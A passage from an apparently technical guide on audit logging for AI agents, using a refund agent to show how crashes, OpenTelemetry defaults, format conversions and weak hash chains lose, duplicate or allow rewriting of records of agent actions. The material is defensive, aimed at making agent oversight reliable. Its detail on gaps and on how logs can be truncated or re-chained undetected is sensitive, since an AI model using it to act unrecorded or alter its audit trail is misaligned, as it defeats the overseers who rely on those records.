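| 2 | 2 | The harness repeats effects and nothing stops the duplicate |
| 2 | 1 | The harness repeats the request, but the service recognises it |
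| 1 | 1, and the run finishes | The harness found the earlier payment or recovered its result |
| 1 | 1, but the run never finishes | The harness avoids a duplicate only because it can't recover |

The count should include payments that the agent later reversed. As Li points out, a refunded double charge was still charged.

Testing only one crash point can miss duplicate effects. In one of Khan's tests, killing the run just after the effect led to a duplicate, but killing it before the effect or after the framework's save did not. In other LangGraph tests, completed work ran again even though its result had been saved. Builders should therefore repeat the test, killing the run after each save, and do so again after every framework upgrade.

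A second version of the test covers approvals. The tester pauses the run at R4's approval, has two processes answer it at the same moment, and makes the approved step last a few seconds so that the two overlap. The tester then counts the payments and, separately, the recorded uses of the approval. Both counts should be one, and the log should show that the harness refused the other process.

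## Getting events from the running agent into the log

The customer received refund R9 and the harness marked it as completed, but the archive has no entry for it. The entry was lost in the software that collects and forwards events. Much software of this kind follows OpenTelemetry, an open-source standard for how programs produce and export records of their own activity. Its defaults suit monitoring, where losing a few records is usually better than slowing down the service. An audit trail that keeps those defaults can lose records for the same reason.

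OpenTelemetry can record an agent's activity as spans and log records. A span describes one operation, such as a tool call, with a start and an end. Related spans share a trace ID. A log record describes a single moment. The OpenTelemetry SDK, a library inside the harness, sends both to a log store, sometimes through a separate program called the Collector.

### Sampling

Storing every span is expensive, so many operators keep only a random share of traces. Under the defaults in OpenTelemetry's *Tracing SDK*, a program keeps every trace it starts, but when it receives a request, it follows the caller's decision. If a web server keeps 10% of its traces and calls a harness that uses these defaults, the harness discards its own spans for the other 90% of requests.

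The SDK decides whether to record a span before the span begins, so it can't favour runs that later go wrong. Suppose it keeps 10% of runs at random and the agent takes a prohibited action in three runs. The chance that the archive holds none of the three is 0.9³, or about 73%. For a 95% chance of storing at least one, the operator would have to keep about 63% of runs. A sample is enough to estimate how long refunds take, but checking a rule that applies to every refund requires a record of every run.

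By default, the SDK described in OpenTelemetry's *Logs SDK* keeps log records even when sampling discards the trace they belong to. A builder can therefore sample spans for monitoring and write approvals and payments as log records.

### The export queue

The SDK usually holds records in memory and sends them in batches. The two SDK specifications and OpenTelemetry's *Common specification concepts*, all marked stable, give these defaults:

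| Setting | Spans | Log records |
|---|---|---|
| Queue size | 2,048 | 2,048 |
| Delay between exports | 5 seconds | 1 second |
| Largest batch | 512 | 512 |
| Export timeout | 30 seconds | 30 seconds |
| Attributes (named fields) per record | 128 | 128 |
| Length of an attribute's value | Unlimited | Unlimited |
| Levels of nesting in a value | 64 | 64 |

The SDK drops records when the queue is full. Suppose the harness emits a burst of 5,000 events into an empty queue, and no export happens until the burst is over. The queue holds 2,048 events, so the SDK drops 5,000 − 2,048 = 2,952, or about 59%. OpenSearch's *Batching & Performance* recommends a queue of 4,096 to 8,192 in production. A queue of 4,096 would still lose 904 events from this burst, while one of 8,192 would lose none.

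The SDK normally exports spans as soon as 512 are waiting, so bursts cause losses mostly when the network or the log store is slow. If one export hangs for the full 30 seconds, even a queue that started empty will overflow at any rate above about 68 spans per second.

The exporter can retry a failed export, but once it reports failure, the SDK has to drop the whole batch. Ending a span returns no information about delivery, so the harness doesn't detect the loss. OpenTelemetry defines a metric for the size of the queue, and the Collector counts the spans it drops. These figures usually go to a monitoring system, so an auditor who has only the archive won't see them unless the builder copies them into the log.

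### When the process stops

An orderly shutdown sends the spans still in the queue until it reaches its time limit. A forced kill loses them. With default settings, the loss may be the last five seconds of finished spans, or more if an export was already under way.

Unfinished spans are a bigger problem for payments. The SDK's built-in processors export a span only after it ends. If the harness crashes during a payment call, its span never reaches the archive, even if the service has paid. The span for the first R4 payment in the crash described earlier would be missing for this reason. To avoid this, the harness can write a log record of the intended payment before making the call. OpenTelemetry's "simple" processor passes each record to the exporter immediately, but the export can still fail, so the harness also needs its own copy on disk.

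### Fields that never arrive, or arrive changed

An entry can reach the archive without the fields an examiner needs. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* sets out which fields to record for model and tool calls. For a tool call, the conventions require only the type of operation and, if the call failed, the type of error. They recommend the tool's name and the call's identifier. Arguments, results, prompts and model outputs are opt-in because they are often large and sensitive. An entry for a refund can therefore follow the conventions without including the order, amount or payee.

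The conventions are also unfinished. Wang (2026), in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, reports that they moved to their own repository in June 2026 and still had "Development" status and no official release as of 21 August. Libraries that follow version 1.36.0 or earlier are supposed to keep doing so until the operator opts in to newer names, so two services in one company may use different names for the same field. Each log entry should therefore include the version of the conventions it follows.

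Size limits remove further details. The SDK discards attributes beyond the 128th and replaces lists or maps nested deeper than 64 levels with an empty value. It may log a warning but doesn't have to. By default, a span can also hold only 128 events, so a harness that records a whole run as one span may lose every tool call after the 128th. Log stores add their own limits. Google Cloud caps the names of trace attributes at 512 bytes, and New Relic says it will "prune, truncate, or otherwise modify attributes". The SDK's limits don't apply to the main body of a log record, so the arguments of a refund call are safer there.

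Truncation can look like tampering. If the harness computes a digest of the arguments and the SDK then shortens them, the stored text won't match the digest. Recording the original length next to the digest would let an auditor recognise the truncation.

The conventions let an operator install code that edits messages before the SDK records them, for example to redact details, and don't require the edited version to be marked. If this code masks the payee's account number, an examiner can't check that the approved payee received the money. Replacing the number with a digest computed with a secret key would allow this check without revealing the number. An ordinary digest is weaker because someone could try every possible account number until one matched.

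For production systems, the conventions recommend storing prompts and outputs separately and putting a reference in the span. This allows stricter access rules, but both stores need to keep their data for the same length of time, or the references may point to deleted data.

When a conversation grows long, the harness may replace older messages with a summary. Suppose a manager wrote "ask me before refunding more than $100", the summary left this out, and the agent then refunded $250. A log of the full conversation would make it look as if the model ignored the instruction, even though the model no longer had it. A log of only the final prompt would not contain the instruction. The harness should record each summary as an event that identifies the messages it replaced.

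### Duplicate entries and disagreeing clocks

If the log store saves a batch but its acknowledgement gets lost, the exporter may send the batch again, leaving the archive with two entries for each event in it. Removing entries with identical content is risky, because two real payments of $60 for R4 could also look identical. Span IDs can distinguish duplicates from separate calls, because copies of a span share the same ID. OpenTelemetry's log records have no identifier of their own, so the harness has to add one.

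Events can appear in the wrong order when systems' clocks disagree. Suppose a manager approves a refund and the payment follows 100 milliseconds later, but the payment service's clock is 300 milliseconds behind the approval system's. The log will show the payment 200 milliseconds before the approval. A log record can hold both the time the event happened and the time the SDK observed it, but both can come from the same wrong clock. An approval number in the payment request is better evidence of the order, because the harness couldn't have sent that number before the approval system issued it.

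### Identifiers that must survive every hop

If a request arrives without a valid trace ID, the SDK creates a new one. A proxy that strips the ID therefore splits a run into two traces, each of which may look complete. A crash can also split a run, because the resumed process starts a new trace unless the harness saved the old ID.

The conventions also define a conversation ID but require it only when available. Honeycomb, a service for analysing logs, needs it on every span to group an agent's activity. An identifier is also useless if no software reads it. *Standardize thread/caller correlation on AI OTel spans (map tags to gen_ai.conversation.id)*, a developer's proposal for the web publishing system Drupal, describes a module that puts such identifiers in tags with undocumented prefixes. One change introduced a prefix that no existing tool reads.

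For the refund agent, the following identifiers are enough to join the layers:

| Identifier | Created by | Where else it must appear | What an examiner can match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run number | Harness, which also saves it in each checkpoint | Every event, approval and payment request | All entries from one run |
| Process number | Harness, at each start or resume | Every event | Repeats and the process that caused them |
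| Tool call ID | Model's vendor or harness | Harness events and the tool's result | A result and the call that produced it |
| Approval number | Approval layer | Payment request and payment record | A payment and its authorisation |
| Payment identifier | Payment service | Harness's outcome event | A log entry and the actual payment |
| Event ID | Harness | Archive | Two copies of one event |

These identifiers connect entries but don't establish who acted. If the agent uses Alice's login or a shared service account, the payment service records only that account's name. A run number in the payment's reference field helps identify the run, but any program with the same credential could send that number. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for an agent's name and identifier, which have the same weakness because they are set on the harness's side.

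Giving each agent its own credential provides stronger evidence, because the payment service itself then records the agent's identity. The request should also name the person the agent is acting for, since an agent may work for many people in a day.

### A ledger under load

Events can also disappear while software writes them to the log. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) presents a system in which different components propose, approve, execute and review an agent's actions and record them in a shared append-only file. The file was complete when the test cases ran one after another, but 9.66% of entries disappeared when two processes wrote at the same time. The loss rose to 21.93% with four processes and 31.32% with eight, and twelve lines were only partly written. The code that read the file skipped damaged lines without reporting an error.

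Jing stopped entries from disappearing by making each process lock the file, write the whole entry at once and wait until the operating system had saved it to disk. In five repetitions with one, two, four and eight processes, none were lost, but each write took about 4.5 times as long. The log still needs a separate check to count damaged lines.

Reading speed matters too, because Jing's system reads the ledger before acting, for example to check whether an approval has already been used. With 50,000 entries, finding a recent approval took 164 milliseconds and finding the oldest entry took 676. Reading backwards from the end of the file cut these times to 0.83 and 228 milliseconds. Old entries are still slow to find, so someone could slow the system down by repeatedly presenting old approvals. Jing recommends indexing the ledger or splitting it into segments.

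Some of the measured slowdown came from the test program, which kept reading the whole ledger to fetch the last entry. In day-long runs, each additional 10,000 entries added 50 milliseconds before the fix to the system and 25 afterwards. After the test program was also corrected, a six-hour run showed an increase of only 4.6 milliseconds. All these results come from one Windows computer writing to a plain file, so the loss rates are a poor guide to other systems, but they show that a single-writer test can miss a serious fault.

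### What happened to R9

Several of these faults could have removed R9's entry, but they would not all leave the other nine in place.

| Fault | What it removes | Could it remove only R9? |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling whole runs | Every entry in the run | No |
| Forced exit before a flush | The last entries before the exit | Yes, if the harness saved R9 as completed, died, and resumed with R10 |
| Full queue | Entries emitted while the queue is full | Yes, if other runs in the same process filled it |
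| Failed export | Every entry in one batch | Yes, if no other refund was in the batch |
| Several processes writing without a lock | Unpredictable entries | Yes |

A failed export explains the missing entry with the fewest extra assumptions. Suppose the agent pays one refund every ten seconds. With a five-second delay between exports, each batch contains at most one refund. The network fails as the SDK sends R9's batch, the exporter gives up, and the SDK drops the batch. The network then recovers in time for R10. The harness had already marked R9 as completed when the payment service replied, so its list is correct. Nothing in the archive's nine entries distinguishes this run from one with only nine refunds.

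### Continue or stop when logging fails

OpenTelemetry is designed to keep the program running, so under its specifications, accepting a record should not block the program or raise an error. The Go SDK drops spans when the queue is full, although *batch_span_processor.go* includes an option to wait for space instead. Waiting prevents that loss, but a slow log store then slows the agent.

Suppose the archive is unreachable for 30 minutes and the agent pays two refunds per minute. If the agent continues, 60 payments may have no archive entry. If it stops, 60 customers wait. Both options carry a security risk, because an attacker who can break the logging can act unrecorded if the agent is set to continue, or shut it down if it is set to stop.

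When the archive is unavailable, whether the agent should stop can depend on the action. An agent that looks up an order can usually continue while the harness counts the missing entries. Before a payment, the harness can save a record of the intended payment to local disk and forward it once the archive recovers, so the agent needs to stop only if the local write also fails. This adds a disk write to each payment, and anyone who controls the harness's machine can alter the entry until the harness forwards it.

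The harness has to decide whether to proceed before it makes a payment, because stopping afterwards can't undo the payment. If it can log the intended payment but not the outcome, it should make no further payments and leave the log entry open until it has queried the payment service.

Jing tested the system under deliberate faults, including an unwritable ledger, a missing policy file and malformed requests. The system refused to act in 87.5% of these tests. That figure combines several kinds of fault, so it doesn't show how reliably the system stops when only logging fails. The measured rate also fell to 81.2% at one point because a code change had added a write path that the artificial fault didn't reach. Anyone running such a test should confirm that the write failed.

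### Making gaps visible

The harness can number its events before they enter the export queue. If the ten refund events are numbered 1 to 10, the archive will hold 1 to 8 and 10, and the missing 9 will be obvious. Numbers that the archive assigns on arrival would not reveal the loss, because they would run from 1 to 9 without a gap.

A resumed process may restart its event count from an old checkpoint and use the same numbers twice. Starting a new series for each process, identified by the process number, avoids this and lets several processes work at once without sharing a counter. Sampled events need a separate series because the gaps left by sampling would otherwise hide accidental ones.

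Sequence numbers alone can't reveal a loss at the end of a run. If R10's entry were missing instead of R9's, the archive would hold 1 to 9 and look complete. An end marker with the final count of 10 would expose the loss. If the end marker is missing too, the auditor can infer from the unmatched start marker that the run either stopped early or lost its last entries.

A run can also be missing from the log entirely, including its markers. To help detect this, each harness process can write a heartbeat entry at a fixed interval, even when idle. Each heartbeat should list the runs started since the previous one and the latest sequence number in each series. One heartbeat per minute adds 1,440 entries per process per day. Heartbeats must use the same queue and network as other events, because a separate route could keep working while the main one fails. A program outside the harness must watch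 for late heartbeats, because a stopped harness can't report that it has stopped.

These measures can detect the loss of an event only if the harness emitted it. A model reply that the harness discards without recording never gets a number. The first R4 payment doesn't get one either, unless the harness numbered and saved the intention to pay before calling the payment service.

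## Describing origin and responsibility: provenance standards

A shared approval number lets an examiner join two log entries, but it doesn't show how they are related. They might be a request and its result, or two attempts at the same payment. A provenance record describes the relation by identifying which inputs, activities and parties produced a result.

The most general vocabulary for describing origin and responsibility is PROV, which the World Wide Web Consortium adopted in 2013. *PROV-DM* (Moreau and Missier, 2013) defines its three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file, an approval or a database row. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is any party with some responsibility for an activity, an entity or another agent's activity. This definition covers much more than AI agents. The clerk who asked for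 a refund, the harness and the company that runs the payment service can all be PROV agents.

### One refund in PROV

Suppose Alice, a clerk, asks the refund agent to handle R8, the $250 refund. The refund agent passes the payment to a sub-agent, which calls the payment tool, and the payment service adds a row. In PROV's text notation, most relations point from a result back to its source.

| PROV statement | Meaning |
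|---|---|
| `agent(alice)`, `agent(refund-agent)`, `agent(sub-agent)` | Three parties have some responsibility |
| `entity(approval-R8)`, `entity(row-R8)` | The manager's approval and the payment service's row |
| `activity(handle-R8)`, `activity(pay-R8-try1)` | Handling the case, and the first call to the payment tool |
| `actedOnBehalfOf(refund-agent, alice, handle-R8)` | The refund agent handled the case for Alice |
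| `actedOnBehalfOf(sub-agent, refund-agent, pay-R8-try1)` | The sub-agent made the call for the refund agent |
| `wasInformedBy(pay-R8-try1, handle-R8)` | The call used something that handling the case produced |
| `used(pay-R8-try1, approval-R8)` | The call used the approval |
| `wasGeneratedBy(row-R8, pay-R8-try1)` | The call produced the row |
| `wasDerivedFrom(row-R8, approval-R8)` | The approval influenced the row |

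Under PROV's inference rules, a delegation statement associates both of its agents with the activity named in the statement, meaning that each had a role in that activity. The sub-agent's delegation names the payment call, so the sub-agent and the refund agent are both associated with that call. Alice's delegation covers only `handle-R8`, and PROV has no rule that chains delegations, so the rules don't associate her with the payment. If the record should show Alice's responsibility for the payment, the builder has to add a statement that names the payment call. A mistaken statement that the refund agent made the call for Bob would likewise be enough to associate Bob with the payment.

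The `used` statement doesn't establish that the approval was still in effect or that it covered $250. A builder can attach these details as attributes, but PROV has no rules for interpreting them. Whoever writes the record must also judge whether a result was derived from an input, because Moreau and Missier deliberately leave open when an input counts as having influenced a result.

### What a validity check catches

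*Constraints of the PROV Data Model* (Cheney, Missier and colleagues, 2013) defines when a PROV record is valid, in a sense close to logical consistency. One of its rules is that an activity can't use an entity before another activity has generated it. To test such rules, a validator builds a graph of events, with edges for "precedes" and "strictly precedes". The record is invalid if the graph has a loop that includes a "strictly precedes" edge.

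Suppose a supervisor noticed R7, the $400 refund paid at 14:05, and approved it only at 14:20. The harness records that the payment row derives from the approval. The approval system records that the approval derives from the payment row, because the supervisor used that row to fill in the form. Together, these records form a loop in which the approval and the payment must each come strictly before the other, so validation fails.

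Without the approval system's statement, the record passes, even if it includes both times. PROV validation ignores clock times because different systems' clocks may disagree. Cheney and colleagues allow applications to flag suspicious times but don't require it. A company that requires approval before payment therefore needs its own test of the order.

A PROV document can also pass validation when the accounts from different layers conflict. PROV lets a builder put statements into named bundles and attribute each bundle to its source, for example one to the harness and another to the payment service. This is a good way to keep the two accounts apart, but a validator checks each bundle separately. If the harness's bundle contains one payment for R4 and the payment service's bundle contains two, both bundles and the whole document are still valid.

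A consistent record can be false in simpler ways too. Someone could change R8's amount to $2,500, replace Alice with Bob throughout, or delete every statement about R9, and the record would remain valid. Validation is still useful, mainly because it catches mistakes in the software that produces the record.

### PROV-AGENT

PROV-AGENT, which Renan Souza and colleagues published in 2025, extends PROV to AI agents in scientific workflows. It represents the AI agent as a subtype of PROV's agent, each model call and tool execution as an activity, and prompts and responses as entities. A tool execution links back to the model call that led to it. Developers capture these records by adding markers to their tool functions and wrapping the program that calls the model.

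Recording model calls separately from tool executions would help with R4. The record should show two tool executions linked to one model call if the harness repeated the payment after a crash, or two model calls if the model generated the payment request twice. This works only if the first execution's record survived the crash and the resumed process kept the original model call's identifier.

The evaluation used a 3D-printing workflow that ran across edge devices, cloud services and a supercomputer. It showed that users could trace an agent's decision back to its prompt and input data, and forward to later steps. This is good evidence that the model can express such questions, but the evaluation did not measure how many actions the capture software misses. That software runs inside the harness, so it has the same gaps as the harness's own log.

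### Formats for signed claims

A PROV record carries no signature of its own. Four other formats do involve signatures, but they cover different things.

| Format | Signed content | Signer | Layer it describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| C2PA | A claim about a media file's origin and edits | Usually the maker of the camera or software, or a publisher | A finished file |
| in-toto | The permitted steps of a software build, and a record of each step | The project owner signs the plan, and whoever performs a step signs its record | Approval and execution of a build |
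| SLSA build provenance | The source, settings and builder behind a program | The build platform, from level 2 | The build platform |
| SCITT | A statement, and a receipt for its registration | The issuer signs the statement, and a transparency service signs the receipt | Storage |

C2PA attaches a signed manifest to an image, video or document, and a digest ties the manifest to the content. If the refund agent produces a PDF receipt for the customer, C2PA can show which software signed the PDF and whether anyone has altered it since, but the PDF may still describe a payment that never happened. Anyone can strip the manifest from a file, so a missing manifest proves little.

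in-toto comes closest to the problem of tying actions to approvals. The signed plan lists each step and who may perform it. Each performer signs the digests of the files that went in and came out, and a verifier checks that the right parties acted and that the files match from step to step. A refund process could copy this pattern, but a payment is not a file. The payment service would have to issue a signed record of it before there was anything to match.

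SLSA sets graded requirements for build records. At level 3, the platform must prevent the build's steps from accessing its signing key. The same rule makes sense for agents, where code that the model can influence shouldn't hold the key that signs the agent's record. For a coding agent, build provenance can link a released program to a specific version of the source, but it doesn't record who approved the agent's changes.

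*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains* (Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, 2026) describes SCITT. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service, which checks it against a registration policy, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt. The receipt proves that the statement was registered, but not that it is true, so the statement "R4 paid once" could have a valid receipt even if it were false. R9 would have no receipt, because nobody submitted a statement about it.

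SCITT's architecture is further along than the agent-specific proposals below. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, issued it as a Proposed Standard in June 2026. The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists the companion programming interface as still in the editor's queue.

### Two IETF drafts for agents

Anyone can submit an individual draft to the IETF, and it expires after six months unless renewed. The IETF has endorsed neither of the following drafts. In *Agent Use of Delegation and Interaction Traceability (AUDIT)*, Kühlewind (2026) requested a session to form a working group on agent auditing, but the IETF declined the request on 6 July 2026.

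#### A log format

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a format with twelve mandatory fields per record. Nine cover the identity of the record, agent and session, the agent's version, the time, the type and details of the action, its outcome, and a "trust level" for how well the agent's identity has been verified. Two more hold the previous record's identifier and digest, which form a hash chain. The twelfth, `record_phase`, shows whether the recorder wrote the entry before, during or after the action.

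The Sharif draft of March 2026 lacked that last field. Implementers pointed out that a log written entirely after the payments could follow the format without proving that any check came before them. The August version requires systems classed as high-risk under the EU AI Act to write one record before any payment and another after it. A refund agent that isn't high-risk can still conform while recording payments only afterwards, which would leave R4's first payment out of the log, so builders should adopt the stricter rule whatever their legal category.

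The format also forbids storing raw inputs and outputs, and records a tool's arguments only as a digest. This protects customers' privacy, but an examiner can't read the order or payee from the record and has to get the original arguments from another store.

To erase personal data, an operator replaces a record with a "tombstone" that contains the original record's digest, and validators accept the break in the chain. Because the next record also contains that digest, anyone who can edit the file could copy the digest into a tombstone and erase the details of a payment they wanted to hide. The deletion would be visible, but the chain wouldn't show whether anyone had authorised it.

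The draft's compliance tables are unreliable. They describe ISO/IEC 24970 as a standard on AI life cycles, although it is the logging standard discussed earlier. The August version also lists August 2026 as the start of the EU's logging duties, although the EU had already postponed them.

#### An architecture for several organisations

Kühlewind and Birkholz (2026), in *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, address the case where a user's agent calls another company's agent, which calls a third company's service. They propose four types of record:

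- Interaction records hold prompts, replies, approvals and refusals.
- Action records hold calls to tools and services, at the point where the call took effect.
- Delegation records hold who gave authority to whom, with its scope and limits.
- Authorization transition records hold each change in permissions, with the old state, the new state, the cause and the responsible party.

All four share a trace identifier. Each record also identifies the event that led to it, and an action record names both the actor and the person it acted for. These details travel with the request, in an access token or in web headers, so the payment service could copy them into its own record, which would make its account of R8 much easier to match with the approval. Records can also refer to a SCITT receipt or an attestation, which is signed evidence about the software that was running when the record was made.

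The authorization transitions are the most useful addition for refunds. An examiner who replays them in order can work out which permissions were in force at any moment, including after a manager withdrew an approval.

The draft's sample records, read together, show why someone has to do that replay. In one, an agent creates a calendar event at 10:00. In another, with the same trace identifier, the user doesn't grant permission to write to the calendar until 10:02. In a third, the agent gives a sub-agent permission to send email, though no sample shows that the agent had that permission itself. The samples are meant only to illustrate the fields, and each is well formed, so a validator that checked records one at a time would accept all of them.

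The draft is also unclear about who writes an action record. Its overview assigns action records to the agent and separate "service records" to outside services, but its list of types has no service record. For R4, the action record could therefore be either the harness's account or the payment service's. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that the architecture can't deal with a service that refuses to record what happened, or with collusion among operators in every role.

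### What translation between formats removes

An audit trail that covers several vendors' agents will probably involve converting logs from one format to another. An individual IETF draft defines a common format for conversation records, so that software can translate different agents' native logs into it. Each conversion can produce a well-formed record that supports fewer conclusions than the original.

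A PROV record can lose a retry if both attempts have the same name. Suppose a converter turns R4's two payment attempts into PROV activities and names both `pay-R4`. If it keeps their different start times, validation fails because one activity can't have two start times. If it drops the times, which PROV permits, the rules merge the attempts into one activity and the record passes validation. If the converter also gives both payment rows the same name, those merge too, and the only remaining sign of the double payment may be a row with two payment identifiers. Including the process number and attempt number in each activity's name keeps the attempts separate.

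A converter might reduce a manager's approval to the label `approved="yes"` on the payment, which loses the approver, the approved amount, the expiry and any withdrawal. Sharif's format has no action type for a person's approval. The closest match is a "decision" of type "approve", but the draft defines decisions as ones the agent makes autonomously, so recording a manager's approval of R8 this way would make it look like the agent's own. The builder can avoid this by adding fields for the approver and approval number to the action's details.

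The same word can also mean different things in different records. In Sharif's format, an outcome of "success" means "authorised" in a record written before the action and "completed" in one written afterwards. If ten refunds each leave both records, a dashboard that ignores `record_phase` will count twenty successes. It will also count a success for a refund that the agent authorised but never paid.

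Conversion can corrupt the links between records just as easily. Sharif's `parent_record_id` identifies the previous record in the file, while Kühlewind and Birkholz's `parent_id` identifies the event that led to the action. If a converter copies `parent_record_id` into `parent_id`, and the R4 call immediately follows the reply for R3 in the file, the new record will wrongly show R3's refund as the cause of R4's.

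Conversion can also make digests impossible to check. Sharif's hash chain covers every field in a record, but the spreadsheet export leaves out most optional fields, so nobody can recompute the chain from it. Sharif therefore requires operators to keep the full version as the authoritative record. Similarly, two PROV files can be equivalent under PROV's rules but list their statements in a different order, so a signature on one won't verify on the other.

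The safest approach is to keep the native log unchanged and treat every conversion as a copy. The copy should include the original's digest and the converter's version. Before relying on a converter, the builder can run it on a log that contains a retry, a rejected approval and a withdrawn approval, and check that all three are still distinct in the output.

### Choosing a format

A good first test of a provenance format is whether it has a separate field for each item an examiner needs, such as the approval number, attempt number and payment identifier. Free-text descriptions don't count, since software can't check them reliably. It also matters who can write and sign the record. A signature from the harness protects the harness's account of events from later changes, but a signed record from the payment service adds a second account.

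Format stability matters for records a company must keep for years. PROV has been a stable recommendation since 2013. Sharif's format added a mandatory field within five months, so a record that followed the March draft does not conform to the August draft. Its records also have no field for the format's version, so a builder who adopts it should add one.

| What the examiner needs to establish | Suitable format | What the builder still has to supply |
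|---|---|---|
| Which inputs and parties led to a result | PROV, or PROV-AGENT for model calls | Approval details, tests of time order, signatures |
| What the agent did, step by step | The harness's own event log, perhaps with Sharif's fields | Readable arguments, human approvals, a format version |
| Who held which permission at a given moment | Kühlewind and Birkholz's authorization transitions | A fixed schema, since their field names are placeholders |
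| Which source and build produced a program | in-toto with SLSA | The agent's instructions and the approval of its changes |
| Where a media file came from | C2PA | Evidence that the file's contents are true |
| That a record existed when its issuer registered it | SCITT | Evidence that the record is true and that none are missing |

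## Storing the log so that later changes show

Once the entry for R8 is in the archive, anyone who can write to the archive can change $250 to $25, delete the entry or replace the whole file. A tamper-evident log lets a reader detect these changes but doesn't prevent them. It also doesn't check whether what the harness wrote was true. Dai and colleagues showed in an experiment that a hash chain still verifies when its entries are false.

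The methods differ in which changes they expose and whom the reader has to trust. Some expose an intruder's changes but rely on the operator being honest, while others can also expose changes made by the operator.

### From digests to a hash chain

A digest is a short value that a hash function computes from data. SHA-256, a common hash function, always produces 32 bytes. Changing one character of the data gives a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 digest. A digest stored beside each log entry reveals accidental damage, but not deliberate edits or deletions. Someone who edits an entry can recompute its digest, and someone who deletes an entry removes the digest with it.

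A hash chain makes each digest depend on all the earlier entries:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) ‖ entry i)

Here H is the hash function, ‖ joins two pieces of data, and h(0) is a fixed starting value. If someone changes R3's amount from $40 to $400, h(3) and every later digest change. Deleting R3 or swapping it with R4 also breaks the chain.

However, the formula is public, so someone who can rewrite the file can change R3 and recompute every digest from h(3) onward. This takes well under a second for a few thousand entries, and the new chain will pass verification. Only a reader who kept h(3) or a later digest from the old chain can detect the change. Deleting entries from the end is even easier, because the remaining entries already form a valid chain.

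Where the chain is computed also affects whether it can reveal lost entries. If the archive computes it on arrival, the chain still verifies when R9 never arrives. If the harness computes it before sending, the missing R9 breaks the chain, but deleting R9 from the archive would cause the same break. Sequence numbers don't distinguish loss from deletion either. A signed receipt from the archive for each entry would, as long as the harness stores the receipts outside the archive.

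### Keys that the logging machine destroys

A message authentication code (MAC) is a digest computed with a secret key, so an intruder without the key can't recompute it. But the harness needs the key to write entries, and an intruder who takes over the harness's machine gets the key too.

Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, limit the damage by changing the key after every entry. The logging machine and a separate trusted machine begin with the same secret key. For each entry, the logging machine does the following:

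1. It adds the entry to the hash chain.
2. It computes a MAC of the new chain digest with the current key, A(i).
3. It computes the next key, A(i+1) = H(A(i)), and permanently erases A(i).

Hash functions can't practically be reversed. An intruder who breaks in after entry 5,600 can use key 5,601 to forge new entries, but can't recover the earlier keys needed to alter old ones. This protection of old entries is called forward integrity. The trusted machine can recompute every key from the first and check the whole log. *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (Bellare and Yee, 2001) gives formal definitions and security proofs for schemes of this kind and applies them to access logs.

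The scheme can't protect anything the machine writes after the break-in. It also leaves one entry exposed if the intruder arrives before the machine has replaced that entry's key.

A log needs extra protection against an intruder who deletes its latest entries. Schneier and Kelsey have the machine write a closing entry and destroy its last key, so an intruder can't shorten a closed log and close it again. But a missing closing entry doesn't prove tampering, because the log may still be open or the machine may have crashed. *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (Zhao, Shoaib and colleagues, 2025) describes how an intruder can exploit this in KennyLoggings, an earlier system that stores its MACs unencrypted, by deleting the latest entries and presenting an older MAC that matches what remains. The paper's own system, Nitro, keeps one running MAC that covers all entries so far and encrypts any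 copy it stores, so the intruder has no older value to present.

Whoever holds the first key can check the log but can also forge it. *Logcrypt* (Holt and Seamons, 2005) separates these two abilities with public-key cryptography. The logging machine signs with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key, such as a customer or regulator, can check the signature but can't produce one. An operator who keeps the old private keys can still rewrite the log and sign it again. John Kelsey, quoted on a mailing list by Travis H. (2006) in *Interesting bit of a quote*, cautions that such logs work only if the machine is trustworthy when it writes them.

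### Merkle trees

Checking one entry against a hash chain means processing every entry between it and a digest the reader trusts. A Merkle tree makes this much cheaper. The log computes a digest for each entry, joins the digests in pairs and hashes each pair, then repeats this until one digest, the root, remains. For four entries with digests d1 to d4:

root = H(H(d1 ‖ d2) ‖ H(d3 ‖ d4))

To prove that the third entry is in the log, the operator supplies the entry, d4 and H(d1 ‖ d2). The reader computes d3 from the entry, combines it with the other two values and compares the result with the root. This is an inclusion proof, and it needs one digest per level of the tree. A tree of one million entries needs about 20 digests, because 2²⁰ is 1,048,576. At 32 bytes each, they total about 640 bytes.

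In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (2009), Crosby and Wallach compared their tree with a hash chain on a log of 80 million events. The tree needed about 3 kilobytes to prove that a randomly chosen event was present, while a hash chain might need 800 megabytes. Their proofs can hold up to twice as many digests as a plain inclusion proof because they also include a path to the latest entry. Their prototype handled 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when other hardware computed the signatures.

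An inclusion proof covers only one version of the log. To check that the operator hasn't rewritten earlier entries between versions, the reader needs a consistency proof. Suppose an auditor saved the root when the log had 5,000 entries, and the log now has 5,600. The operator supplies enough digests for the auditor to compute both roots from the same tree. If the results match the saved and current roots, the first 5,000 entries have not changed since the auditor saved the root. Under Crosby and Wallach's bound, this takes at most 26 digests, or 832 bytes, while a hash chain would require processing all 600 new entries.

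Crosby and Wallach assume that the operator may be dishonest from the start, which suits a disputed refund better than Schneier and Kelsey's assumption. However, their scheme requires someone to audit the log. An operator who knows that nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers. Auditors also have to compare roots with each other, because an operator could keep two internally consistent logs and show one to the customer and the other to the regulator. At least one auditor must be honest and receive the relevant roots.

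The IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021) applies these proofs to public logs of the certificates that identify websites. Anyone who has seen a log's signed timestamp for a certificate can later request an inclusion proof. If the log doesn't provide one, that is evidence that it has malfunctioned or its operator has cheated. An audit archive's receipts could work the same way. If the harness held a receipt for R9, the missing entry would be evidence that the archive was at fault.

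### Anchors outside the operator's control

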